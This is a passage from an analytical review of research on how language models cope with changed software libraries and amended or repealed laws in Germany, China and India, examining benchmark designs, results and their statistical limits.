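Adding the library version to the prompt barely changed how often models chose the right function. On evolving PyTorch functions, accuracy changed by −0.1 to +1.6 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 2.8 points with it. The paper concludes that models are "version-oblivious".

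The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. It covers only function names, and models very rarely gave a name from the wrong version, so there were few errors that a version label could correct. Models mix up versions more often with parameters, but both tests of parameters always state the version, so there is no score without it to compare.

Giving models the description of the missing function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The researchers call this description documentation, but they had removed the function's name and any mention of versions from it. From the description, a model could learn what the missing call was supposed to do, which is often unclear from half-finished code. The gain is therefore little evidence of whether a model would follow documentation of a change if it were included in the prompt.

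### Too old, too new or invented

The paper's conclusion that models mostly confuse functions rather than invent them holds for some tasks but not others. When GPT-5.1 had to name evolving PyTorch functions from a description, 34% of its answers were names that never existed in the library, and 10% were real functions but the wrong ones. On missing NumPy calls, 5% were invented and 21% were real but wrong. Choosing the wrong real function may not be a mistake about versions.

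When models recalled function signatures, about 4% to 14% of the parameters they listed for changed functions were anachronistic. For every model in all three libraries, parameters that matched no version were more common than anachronistic ones. Some of these may have been valid, because certain functions accept inputs that aren't in their official parameter list.

An anachronistic parameter can be too old or too new, and the paper does not separate the two. For the newest version in the test, it can only be too old. Since anachronistic parameters become more common towards the newest versions, many of them are probably too old.

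A more recent test found that models did worse with older library versions than with newer ones. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, gave models 316 programming tasks and ran the answers under an older and a newer set of library versions. Without any information about versions, Kimi K2.5 solved 31.5% of the tasks under the older set and 41.4% under the newer one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 26.7% and 36.8%. For these two models, naming the library and its version added 2 to 4 percentage points under the older set, and retrieving code from the installed library added about 6.

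This looks like the newer-version error, since the same task was harder when the project used old libraries. But the researchers used GPT-5.4's failures to filter the tasks, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary code. The result is also compatible with the decline in *LibEvoBench*, because a model may default to a version that was common in its training text and do worse the further a project is from that version, whether its libraries are older or newer.

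### Whether a model would look it up

Programmers now mostly use models as agents, which can search documentation, inspect installed libraries and run code. *LibEvoBench* allowed none of this in its main test. The paper argues that an agent still writes hundreds of calls per file from memory and looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. The agent has no reason to notice the gap when an old call still runs.

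He and Xiao's figures support part of this reply, because most old calls kept running after the announcement. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of how models repair code after library changes, also cites an experiment in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. But an agent that runs its code would catch calls that fail outright, as the models in GitChameleon did when given the errors.

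Sonnet 4.6 also had a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch completions. It had a reasoning budget, and every prompt stated the library version, but it never used the tool. This is weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because the instructions were to output only the missing code, which did little to encourage a search. An agent working on a whole project gets much broader instructions.

### Which library versions models choose

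Models also choose versions themselves when they set up a project. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to note a version next to each library they used. The models' choices were very similar. For requests, a library for fetching web pages, three quarters of the versions they gave were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases.

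The median version for each model was also old, released 9 to 31 months before the model's training cutoff. Both ends of that range are doubtful because they belong to Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, whose cutoffs the researchers got by asking the models. The figure for GPT-5.4, about 16 months, is more reliable because it uses a published cutoff.

The researchers suspect that models tend to use older releases because those appear in more documentation and project files. The age of the questions may also have contributed. About three quarters dated from 2020 to 2022, and an old question may lead a model to use an old version, just as old code leads it to use an old function.

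Old versions can contain security flaws that maintainers have since fixed. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks involved at least one library version with a publicly known vulnerability. Not all of this is due to old versions. The sample included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and where a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the latest release as of February 2026.

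When asked for a separate requirements file, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of library uses, so the results mostly describe the latest releases. Still, 28% of tasks had a known vulnerability. When it noted versions next to the libraries, it gave one for 95% of uses, and 46% of tasks had a known vulnerability. As a rough correction, subtracting the first vulnerability rate from the second leaves about 18 percentage points that may be due to its preference for old versions.

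Asking the models to avoid vulnerable versions hardly helped. The share of affected tasks fell from 46% to 44% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 51% to 55% for Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers looked up a suitable version of each library and put it in the prompt, the shares fell to 11% and 15%. Similarly, in *APILOT* (Bai, Xuan and colleagues, 2024), a list of functions to avoid cut the rate at which seven older models recommended deprecated functions from 29% to 6%.

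The old versions also often failed to install. Python 3.12 dropped a component that many older packages need during installation. In a second set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek V3.2's answers installed and passed an automatic check for mismatched calls under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under 3.12. The model's code mostly matched its library versions, but both dated from before Python 3.12.

### Coding agents in late 2026

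Agents can avoid much of this by letting other software choose the version. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested whether two agents chose the latest release of the library they needed in 60 programming tasks, each run three times. The tasks covered six systems for distributing code, including the one for Python packages. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an older release in 29% of the runs that counted, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%.

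Neither agent ever wrote an outdated version number for a Python package. They usually added packages with a command that fetches the latest release, so they didn't need to remember a version number. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code, has no such command, and both agents wrote an outdated version there every time, such as version 4 of a component that had reached version 7.

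Looking up the latest version didn't always lead an agent to use it. In one run DeepSeek found the latest release of a database connector and still chose a much older one "for predictability". A programmer may want an older release for that reason, and Sharma and colleagues note that both agents also chose some older releases because other parts of the project required them. A count of releases that aren't the latest therefore includes some reasonable choices.

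The study measured which versions the agents chose, but not whether their calls matched those versions. An agent can install the newest release of a Python library and then write calls from memory that match an earlier one. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) counted 204 uses of deprecated APIs in finished projects built with Lovable, a tool that makes web applications for people who may not program. Such users are unlikely to recognise a deprecation warning, and the application may work until an update removes the old function.

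## German statutes amended after the training cutoff

Nobody can check a legal answer by running it, as they can with code, so a test of amended statutes needs people who know what the law said on a given day. Prior and colleagues built such a test for German law because they found no earlier dataset that focused on amendments made after a model's training cutoff.

### A tenant's objection by email

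In one question, a tenant receives notice from his landlord on 10 February 2025. He can't find another flat, so on 20 February he emails the landlord to object and explains why moving out would be a hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it is not a letter signed by hand. The model has to say whether the tenant objected in a valid form.

The tenant in the question objected to the termination in a valid form. Section 574b of the German Civil Code used to require such objections to be in "written form", which in German law means a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, according to the legal publisher Haufe, "text form" has been enough. This covers any readable, lasting message that names its sender, including an email. The landlord would have been right if the same exchange had taken place in late 2024. The question includes the dates but not the change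 in the law.

The change came from the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, which the law firm Sonntag & Partner (2024) dates to 23 October 2024. The government had presented its draft on 15 March, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's note *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz beschlossen*. Prior and colleagues set the cutoff for their test at 1 November 2024 and selected provisions whose new versions took effect after that date.

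The study put these questions to two models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* gives 30 September 2024 as the cutoff for the model that the study calls ChatGPT-5.1. Anthropic describes the knowledge of the other model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as reliable up to October 2024 but trained it on web text through November. Both models could therefore have learned about the bill, and Claude possibly about the finished Act. If they got the tenant's case wrong, the reason may be that their training text rarely mentioned the new rule, rather than that it never did.

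### How the test works

Germany has no official machine-readable collection of past versions of its statutes, so the researchers used buzer.de, a private website that records when each version was in force. They covered the Civil Code, the Commercial Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure, the Fiscal Code, the Income Tax Act and the Federal Building Code.

For the questions on recent amendments, a program picked a provision at random and paired its new version with the previous one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro checked that the amendment made a substantive change, such as to a deadline or an amount, and wrote a short case with a reference answer. Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed all 697 questions produced for the benchmark and kept 312. Of these, 115 depend on an amendment that took effect after 1 November 2024. The other 197 concern earlier events governed by an older version of the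 law, and 84 of them require the model to combine several provisions.

Each model answered under four conditions:

| Condition | What the model had besides the question |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing |
| Web search | A search tool that ChatGPT and Claude could use when they chose; DeepSeek received search results automatically |
| Retrieval by similarity | Provisions whose text resembled the question, in the version in force on the relevant date |
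| Retrieval by table of contents | Provisions the model had picked from the statute's table of contents, in the version in force on the relevant date |

Both kinds of retrieval first extract the date from the question with a simple text pattern. The system then excludes every version not in force on that date, and the language model names the statute that applies. In the similarity search, an embedding model converts the question and the pieces of the statute into lists of numbers. The system finds the six pieces closest to the question and gives the language model the full provisions they come from.

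Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it relied on and the version of the statute it applied. A legal expert independently scored 192 of the answers. Agreement between the model and the expert, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for outcomes but 0.55 for the choice of provisions. It was also lower for closed-book and web answers than for answers based on retrieval, so the conditions with the lowest scores also have the least certain ones.

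### Results on recent amendments

The percentages here count only answers that received the full score:

| Model | Condition | Correct outcome | Correct reasoning | Correct version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Closed-book | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Table of contents | 83% | 46% | 73% | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Similarity | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
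| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed-book | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Table of contents | 83% | 50% | 71% | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similarity | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |

None of the closed-book answers had fully correct reasoning. This standard was strict, and only about half the answers met it even with filtered retrieval. That is still a large improvement, and both models also reached the right outcome far more often with the dated text.

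Web search should work well on these questions because the version of the statute that applies is also the current one. Search helped Claude a lot, but ChatGPT applied the correct version hardly more often with search than without it. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often did not search, just as Claude Sonnet 4.6 never searched when completing PyTorch code.

### Why a score below chance points to the old rule

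Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as a valid or an invalid objection. Prior and colleagues note that guessing would get about half of these right, and conclude that ChatGPT's score of 40%, already below half, overstates what it knew.

Because the old and new versions lead to different results in the questions that the reviewers kept, a model that correctly applies the old version to a two-way question will always be wrong, while a model that guesses will be right half the time. If a share s of the answers apply the old version and the rest are guesses, the expected score is

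(1 − s) / 2

A score of 40% corresponds to s = 0.2. Claude's score of 24% includes 22 cases it refused to answer. If all the refusals were counted as wrong, Claude was right in 28 of the 93 cases it answered, or 30%, which corresponds to s = 0.4. If either model got some cases right because it knew the amendment, its share of old-rule answers would have to be higher.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, especially for Claude. Someone flipping a coin would get 46 or fewer of 115 questions right about 2% of the time, and 28 or fewer of 93 about once in 10,000 attempts. The true probabilities are somewhat higher because the questions aren't fully independent. Prior and colleagues count 39 of the 312 questions as duplicates because they concern the same amendment as another question. The Bureaucracy Relief Act also replaced "written" with "text form" in a series of other provisions (Bundesgesetzblatt,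 2024), so a model that missed this one reform could fail several questions.

Scores could also fall below half because some questions may have more than two possible outcomes and because partly correct outcomes don't count in these percentages. Still, the low scores for version suggest the same explanation, and Prior and colleagues report that in most cases the models "confidently applied superseded provisions".

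A closed-book model can also reach a correct outcome with incorrect reasoning. For example, it could answer that the tenant's email was valid on the mistaken ground that email had always satisfied section 574b. Some of the 40% may have come about this way.

### Refusals and the missing texts

Prior and colleagues cite the small number of refusals as evidence that the models rarely signalled uncertainty. That is true of ChatGPT, which never refused when answering from memory, but Claude refused 22 of the 115 questions, almost one in five.

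The instructions make these refusals hard to interpret. The model had to answer solely from the "provided" legal texts and reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. In the closed-book condition there were no texts, so a model that followed the instructions literally would have refused every question. Claude's refusals may therefore reflect doubt about the law or just the absence of the texts. ChatGPT's zero refusals might reflect overconfidence or a reasonable guess that the user wanted an answer anyway. The count also excludes answers that gave a conclusion with a warning that the law might have changed.

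A better test of doubt would tell the model to answer from memory and to say when its information might be out of date. It would also include provisions that have not changed, because a model that refuses those just as often isn't detecting amendments. The benchmark has no such set, which also makes it difficult to tell how much of the low closed-book score comes from outdated knowledge and how much from the general difficulty of German law.

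### Questions governed by older law

The remaining 197 questions test for the opposite mistake. In one of them, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful at the time. An amendment in force since 24 August 2017 lets the police order such samples themselves, so a model that applies the current law will wrongly approve the officer's decision.

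One question that combines several provisions concerns an auditor whose negligence in March 2020 cost a company 1.2 million euros. The company can recover only 1 million, because that was the limit on an auditor's liability at the time. Under the current limit of 1.5 million, it could recover the full loss.

The researchers gave these questions to three newer models. In each cell, the share of correct outcomes on questions about one provision comes before the share on questions about several:

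| Model | Closed-book | Web search | Table of contents | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% / 43% | 47% / 39% | 73% / 62% | 73% / 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% / 26% | 64% / 64% | 81% / 79% | 79% / 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% / 27% | 40% / 30% | 44% / 45% | 50% / 39% |

Here the closed-book scores are weaker evidence that the models applied the wrong version. On two-choice questions about one provision, ChatGPT scored almost exactly what guessing would give. Claude refused 25 of these questions and DeepSeek refused 19, and each got about 45% of the rest right. Some answers probably did apply the current law, but guessing alone could produce these scores.

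Filtered retrieval helped DeepSeek much less than it helped Claude. The model has to name the right statute, and in one of the two methods it also picks the provisions, so a weaker model can end up with the wrong text. Refusals explain ChatGPT's results. With similarity retrieval, it refused 20 of the 84 multi-provision questions, compared with 3 without retrieval, perhaps because it treated the retrieved provisions as incomplete. It answered 75% of the other 64 correctly, about the same rate as Claude, which refused none.

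Prior and colleagues used different models to test recent amendments and older law, so their results can't show whether the same model makes both mistakes. Studies of China's Civil Code address that question more directly.

### Mixed evidence for a recency bias

The researchers checked for recency bias by splitting the older-law questions at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of the period the cases cover. Overall, scores were 0.04 to 0.06 higher for the later cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was statistically significant only with web search, where it was about 0.20 to 0.24.

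Web search may favour fresh pages and so return the current statute even for an old case. The abstract of *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, a study of legal search agents, supports part of this explanation, since it reports that such agents rarely include time limits in their queries. But old versions may also be harder to find online. A provision may have changed several times since 2006, for example, and fewer pages may still quote the 2006 version.

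The split is also a poor test of whether models prefer current law. An older version governs every case in both halves, so a model that always applied the current version would do badly on both and might show no difference between them. The study's conclusion fits the results better than its abstract does. The abstract describes a "marked recency bias" in web search, while the conclusion calls the evidence for recency bias "mixed", with limited support for a bias built into the models themselves.

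### What the date filter depends on

Filtered retrieval was the most accurate method for every model. The filter itself seems to matter, because accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed it on a subset of the questions. They don't report the size of the drop. Without the filter, a search can return several versions of the same provision with almost identical wording.

However, the questions suit this method unusually well. Gemini wrote each older-law case around a date when the right version was in force, so finding the date is much of the work of deciding which version applies.

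In real cases the decisive date can be much harder to find. Under the German federal government's draft tenancy law of July 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechts der Wohn- und Geschäftsraummiete* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the old rules on furniture surcharges would continue to apply to leases signed before the new ones take effect. The version that governs a landlord's notice over unpaid rent would depend on when the tenant failed to pay, and the version that governs a simplified rent increase after building work would depend on when the landlord announced the work. A dispute over one flat could involve all three dates, and a filter that applied a single date to every provision could retrieve the wrong version of some of them.

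For other rules, it doesn't matter which version is used, because the current text still contains the old values. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) gives an example.

In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, models wrote small programs from the German rules on how many of certain operations a hospital must perform each year. The current text of the rules still gives the earlier minimums for complex pancreatic surgery, which were 10 in 2022 and 2023 and 15 in 2024. The paper reports that, for years in which a threshold changed, programs based on the current text scored the same as those based on the version for the relevant date.

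### Newer models and later amendments

Both models in the test of recent amendments are now old. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 may well get the tenant's case right from memory, because their training data could include more than a year of text written since tenants gained the right to object by email.

A model with a later cutoff has the same problem with later amendments. Since 31 July 2026, manufacturers in Germany have had to repair certain appliances for longer, according to *Recht auf Reparatur kommt* (2026) by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/1799 zur Förderung der Reparatur* (2026) shows that parliament had passed the underlying Act by 25 June. That was about eight weeks after Astra's cutoff at the end of April. The Act implements a European directive from 2024, so Astra may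 know roughly what was coming without knowing the final German rules.

The Fiscal Code, one of the benchmark's six statutes, is also changing. *Entscheidung über Jahressteuergesetz 2026 und Änderung der Abgabenordnung* (Leersch, 2026), on the parliament's website, announces a vote on amendments to it for 12 November 2026, months after both cutoffs.

The tenancy bill could cause a different error. The Walsroder Zeitung's *Neues Mietrecht geplant* (2026) reported that the governing coalition had still not settled the bill in November, but the draft and commentary on it are already online. A model trained on those pages could tell a tenant that the new rules apply before parliament has passed them.

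## Reforms that training data does contain: China's Civil Code and India's contract remedies

A model may miss a German amendment made after its cutoff because the new wording was not in its training text. China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021, years before the cutoffs of most models that researchers have tested on it, so those models' training text covers both the Code and the laws it replaced. If one of them applies the wrong one, the reason is probably not that the reform was missing from its training text.

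### Why courts still apply repealed laws

China's legislature adopted the Civil Code in May 2020. According to the entry *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* in the UN Environment Programme's legal database, the Code has 1,260 articles and repealed nine laws, including those on contracts, property, torts, marriage and inheritance. The Marriage Law had applied since 1981 and the Inheritance Law since 1985, according to the law firm CMS.

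Judges still needed these laws after 2021, because the Code is generally not retroactive. *Einige Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zur zeitlichen Wirkung* (2022), a German translation of the Supreme People's Court's rules from December 2020, sets out the details.

Some cases span the change from the old law to the Code. If a supply contract ran from 2019 to 2022, the old law governs a dispute over a delivery in 2020, and the Code governs one over a delivery in 2021. The Code also governs a wrongful act from 2020 if the damage appeared only in 2021.

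Courts can even apply the Code to events that ended before 2021, so the date of the events does not always determine which version governs. They can do this, for example, where the old law had no relevant rule and using the new one would not clearly harm a party. Suppose a man died in 2019 and his only surviving relative is the daughter of his dead sister. The old law let grandchildren inherit in place of a dead child but had no such rule for nieces. The Code has one, and the niece can rely on it if nobody else inherits and the estate is still unsettled.

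### How TALD-Bench scores an answer

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark, TALD-Bench, from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. Half cite the repealed laws and half the Civil Code. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and has to name the laws and articles that apply. The court's citations are the answer key.

The score for a case is

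provisions where model and court chose the same version / provisions chosen by the model, the court or both

Suppose the court relied on the old versions of provisions A, B and C. The model cites the old version of A, the Code's version of B and an irrelevant provision, D. Only A matches out of the four provisions, so the score is 0.25. If the model had cited the Code's versions of A, B and C, it would have scored 0 despite identifying the right legal issues.

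Huang and colleagues tested nine models at high reasoning settings, on 100 cases from each half in each of four runs:

| Model | Cases under old law | Cases under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.237 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.148 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.135 | 0.843 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.093 | 0.800 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.092 | 0.746 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.080 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.028 | 0.798 |
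| Qwen3-30B | 0.020 | 0.765 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.014 | 0.820 |

Every model scored above 0.70 under the Civil Code and below 0.25 under the old law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about what a model that always cites the Code would score.

Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors were citations of the Code where the old law governed, and at most 14% were the reverse. If a case required three laws, each one that a model missed counted as a third of an error. An answer that cited both versions in an old-law case counted as citing the Code, so these shares may include some hedged answers. A few of the courts' own choices may also be debatable because of the exceptions. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap this large.

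Newer models do better, but the gap remains. In a supplementary test of the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort had the highest score on old-law cases, 0.410. Without reasoning, the same model scored 0.124 on those cases, but it did better on cases under the Code, scoring 0.788 compared with 0.682 at medium effort. Part of the improvement on old-law cases therefore probably comes from citing old law more often in all cases. But the gain was much larger than the loss, which suggests that reasoning also helped the model tell the two kinds of cases apart.

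### What the models knew

To check whether the models knew the old law well enough, Huang and colleagues took 50 provisions that the reform had changed substantially and asked the models whether each text came from the Code or from the earlier statute. The models got 88% to 100% right, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also described 16 situations in the abstract, such as a dispute over events before 2021 where no exception applied, and asked which law governed. Every model got more than 80% right, which someone guessing between two options would do about 1% of the time.

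These questions are easier than the real task, because a model can recognise the text of an old provision without recalling its article number when it reads a case. *LexKairos* also reports weaker knowledge of versions. When Li and colleagues asked which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date, an average of 85% of the wrong answers had the right statute with the wrong version label. GPT-5.4 mostly left the label out, while LegalOne-8B mostly added one that did not belong. A reasoning mode changed the mix of these errors but left GPT-5.4's accuracy at about 60%. The test includes successive amendments of the same statute, which are harder to distinguish than the Contract Law and the Civil Code. The results suggest that some failures on TALD-Bench may come from imperfect recall.

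More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.014 and 0.026 on old-law cases from low to maximum effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 0.131 and 0.146. But GPT-5.4 rose from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had the best score in the main test, 0.292, while the reasoning version scored 0.020.

### A reminder about timing

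The researchers then added a short hint to the instructions. The weak version told the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity, without saying which law to choose. With it, GPT-5.4 at high effort rose from 0.237 to 0.416 on old-law cases. The strong version added a summary of the rules and their exceptions. This table shows the effect on several other settings:

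| Model and setting | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 0.082 | 0.444 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.021 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |
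| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |

The weak hint mostly helped models that could reason before answering, perhaps because it prompted them to compare dates and reasoning let them do so. The hint contains no legal rule, so the models that improved must already have known enough to choose the old law in many of these cases.

However, Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases. A model that simply cited old law more often after reading the word "retroactivity" would also improve on this test, but it would do worse on cases under the Code. The strong hint even includes an instruction to check whether the timing "requires applying the old law". Until someone tests the hints on both kinds of case, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from reading the dates and how much from citing old law more often regardless of them.

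Li and colleagues tried something similar for questions about legal deadlines. They prompted Qwen3.5-9B to work out which version of the law applied, then the length of the period and its starting date. They report that this performed about as well as the model's ordinary reasoning mode, with answers 35% to 70% shorter. The prompt changed several steps at once, so it is unknown how much the version check contributed.

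### Uncertainty at the words that name a law

Huang and colleagues suspected that models settle on the Code too quickly and that the hint makes them reconsider. They tested this on four models whose probabilities they could read. In each model's written reasoning, they found the places where it named a law or used a term such as "entry into force". At each place they calculated the entropy of the next piece of text,

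H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible piece v and the logarithm is natural. If the model gives one piece all the probability, H is 0. If it divides the probability equally between two pieces, H is about 0.69. They averaged H over these places and then over the cases.

Both hints raised the scores and average entropy of all four models. For Qwen3-30B, the strong hint raised entropy from 0.315 to 0.462 and the score from 0.020 to 0.450.

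This is consistent with the models having reconsidered, but doesn't show that they did. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next few letters or characters, which may reflect the choice of wording rather than the choice between two laws. The hint can also change the text itself, for example by leading the model to discuss retroactivity at length, so the averages with and without the hint cover different sentences. Higher entropy also doesn't always mean a better answer, since Qwen3-235B's entropy rose slightly from the weak hint to the strong one while its score stayed at about 0.52. A more direct test would compare the probabilities of the two statutes' names at the point where the model commits to one.

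### When the text in the prompt is wrong

A short hint can substantially change a model's answers, and so can a misleading document. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts in which one affects the other, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. GPT-OSS-120B got 62.6% right from memory and 92.5% with the two acts in the prompt. The researchers then altered the documents to support a wrong answer, for example by changing the date from which an act applied. Accuracy fell to 13.4%, although the instructions allowed the model to disregard misleading text.

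Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was often following the altered text. It could answer more than 60% of these questions from memory, so in many cases it must have got a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. Following the text is sometimes reasonable, since a reader without another source might do the same.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more easily misled, but the evidence is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B kept the highest accuracy with altered documents (31.8%) but made the least use of the genuine ones (68.0%). The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, did worse than Qwen3 8B with altered documents. The main implication for the Chinese cases is that a model's default choice of law may be quite easy to override. A model that cites the Code in nearly every case might readily follow the old law if the prompt contained it, and might follow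 the wrong law just as readily.

### What ten Indian cases can establish

One might expect India's 2018 reform to produce the opposite error. It changed the rules on specific performance, in which a court orders someone to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Judges used to have discretion over whether to grant this remedy, but the Specific Relief (Amendment) Act made it the normal one, with exceptions. Many decades of judgments describe the older approach.

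In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026) gave 60 short cases to ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI. Fifty were controls on established contract law, and ten concerned specific relief and the 2018 amendments. The last row of the table, calculated from their counts, gives the chance that at least as many of a system's errors as observed would fall among those ten cases if its errors were spread at random over all 60.

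| Correct answers | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 control cases | 46 (92%) | 40 (80%) | 36 (72%) |
| Ten of these, on damages and contract terms | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Ten cases on the 2018 amendments | 7 (70%) | 6 (60%) | 5 (50%) |
| Chance of this many errors in the ten | 8% | 17% | 16% |

None of these chances is small enough to rule out luck. The 95% interval for a score of 7 out of 10 covers true accuracies from about 35% to 93%. Each system also got only one fewer case right on the amendments than on damages and contract terms, where the reform played no part. The audit would have needed about 45 amendment cases, instead of ten, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop as large as ChatGPT's.

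Not all ten cases test the reform. John and colleagues label one a control, and another rests on a judgment from 1954. A third case depends on whether the amendment applies to earlier contracts. That question is unsettled because in 2024 India's Supreme Court recalled its 2022 ruling on it. The correct response was to acknowledge this, but the prompt required a definitive verdict.

John and colleagues hypothesize that the systems suffer from "precedent overfitting", in which the volume of older judgments outweighs the new statute, but the errors they describe offer little support for this. Meta AI's answer was out of date because it treated the recalled 2022 ruling as settled law, but that ruling came after the reform. Perplexity invented a seven-day notice period that matches neither the old law nor the amended Act, which requires 30 days' notice. Perplexity also searches the web for each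 question, so its mistakes may come from the pages it found.

In the audit, the systems had to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave at least 9 to all 19 of its wrong answers, so a user could not have spotted its mistakes by looking for low ratings.

### Newer, or just better known?

The Chinese results show that models do not always fall back on the older law, but not whether they favour the Code because it is newer or because their training text discusses it more.

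China's Civil Code is prominent. China Daily's *Civil Code compliant judicial interpretation on contracts takes effect* (2023) calls it the first Chinese law to bear the name "code" since 1949. Before the Code took effect, the Supreme People's Court reviewed 591 existing judicial interpretations, according to China Justice Observer's *Supreme Court Issues Interpretations on Civil Code* (2021). That work and the commentary on it put a lot of text about the Code online. But decades of judgments and textbooks cover the old statutes. Without counts from the models' training data, we don't know which law appears more often in it.

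A simple frequency account also doesn't easily explain how models responded to the dates in the cases. A dispute full of dates from 2016 should lead models to use the old Contract Law, but mostly it did not. The association between those dates and the old law may be weak, though, because lawyers kept writing about events from 2016 after the Code took effect.

The two versions of Qwen3-30B presumably share most of their original training text, so the Code is equally new and about equally well covered in both. Yet one scored 0.292 on old-law cases and the other 0.020. The difference probably comes from later training, in which developers may reward answers based on current law because most users want to know the law as it stands. Huang and colleagues mention reinforcement learning, which trains a model on feedback about its answers, as a possible cause but did not test it. Training a model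 to reason doesn't always push it towards new law, since the reasoning versions of DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B did better on old-law cases than the non-reasoning versions.

The models may also have misinterpreted the question. The question in the basic prompt is which provisions should apply "if you encounter the following legal case". A model could interpret this as a case brought today and apply current law. The hint would then work by correcting that misinterpretation.

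Models show no comparable lean towards newer facts about office holders. Hossain and colleagues found that four small models gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one in 53% to 54% of cases, close to an even split. Where a model had learned the later name but ranked the earlier one higher, adding a date brought out the later name 61% to 81% of the time. A reference to time can therefore bring out a newer fact in one test and an older law in another. Hossain and colleagues suspect that models favour older facts because those facts appear more often in training data, but they tested this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families.

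### An experiment to separate the two

To separate newness from attestation, researchers need rules for which the newer version is the less common one. They could invent a country with several hundred rules, each revised once, and train models on text about them. For some rules, most documents would state the old version, and for others the new one. All documents would give dates, and some would explain that a new version governs only later events. The researchers would then ask about cases without mentioning timing and see which version the model applies by default:

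| Documents stating the old and new versions | Prediction if attestation decides | Prediction if newness decides |
|---|---|---|
| 900 old, 100 new | Old version | New version |
| 500 old, 500 new | No clear preference | New version |
| 100 old, 900 new | New version | New version |

The two explanations predict different results only in the first row. China's Civil Code may belong in the last row, where both predict the same mistake.

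The researchers should swap the old and new wording for half of the models, in case one version is easier to learn. They should also vary the order of the documents, include cases from before and after each revision, and drop any rule if a model can't state both versions when asked directly.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found that how often a fact appears in training data predicts whether a model can recall it, but that doesn't establish which of two versions a model will choose when it knows both. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) controlled how strongly models had learned a rule. Earlier work suggested that well-practised rules would resist contrary evidence more, but in this study they resisted it less.

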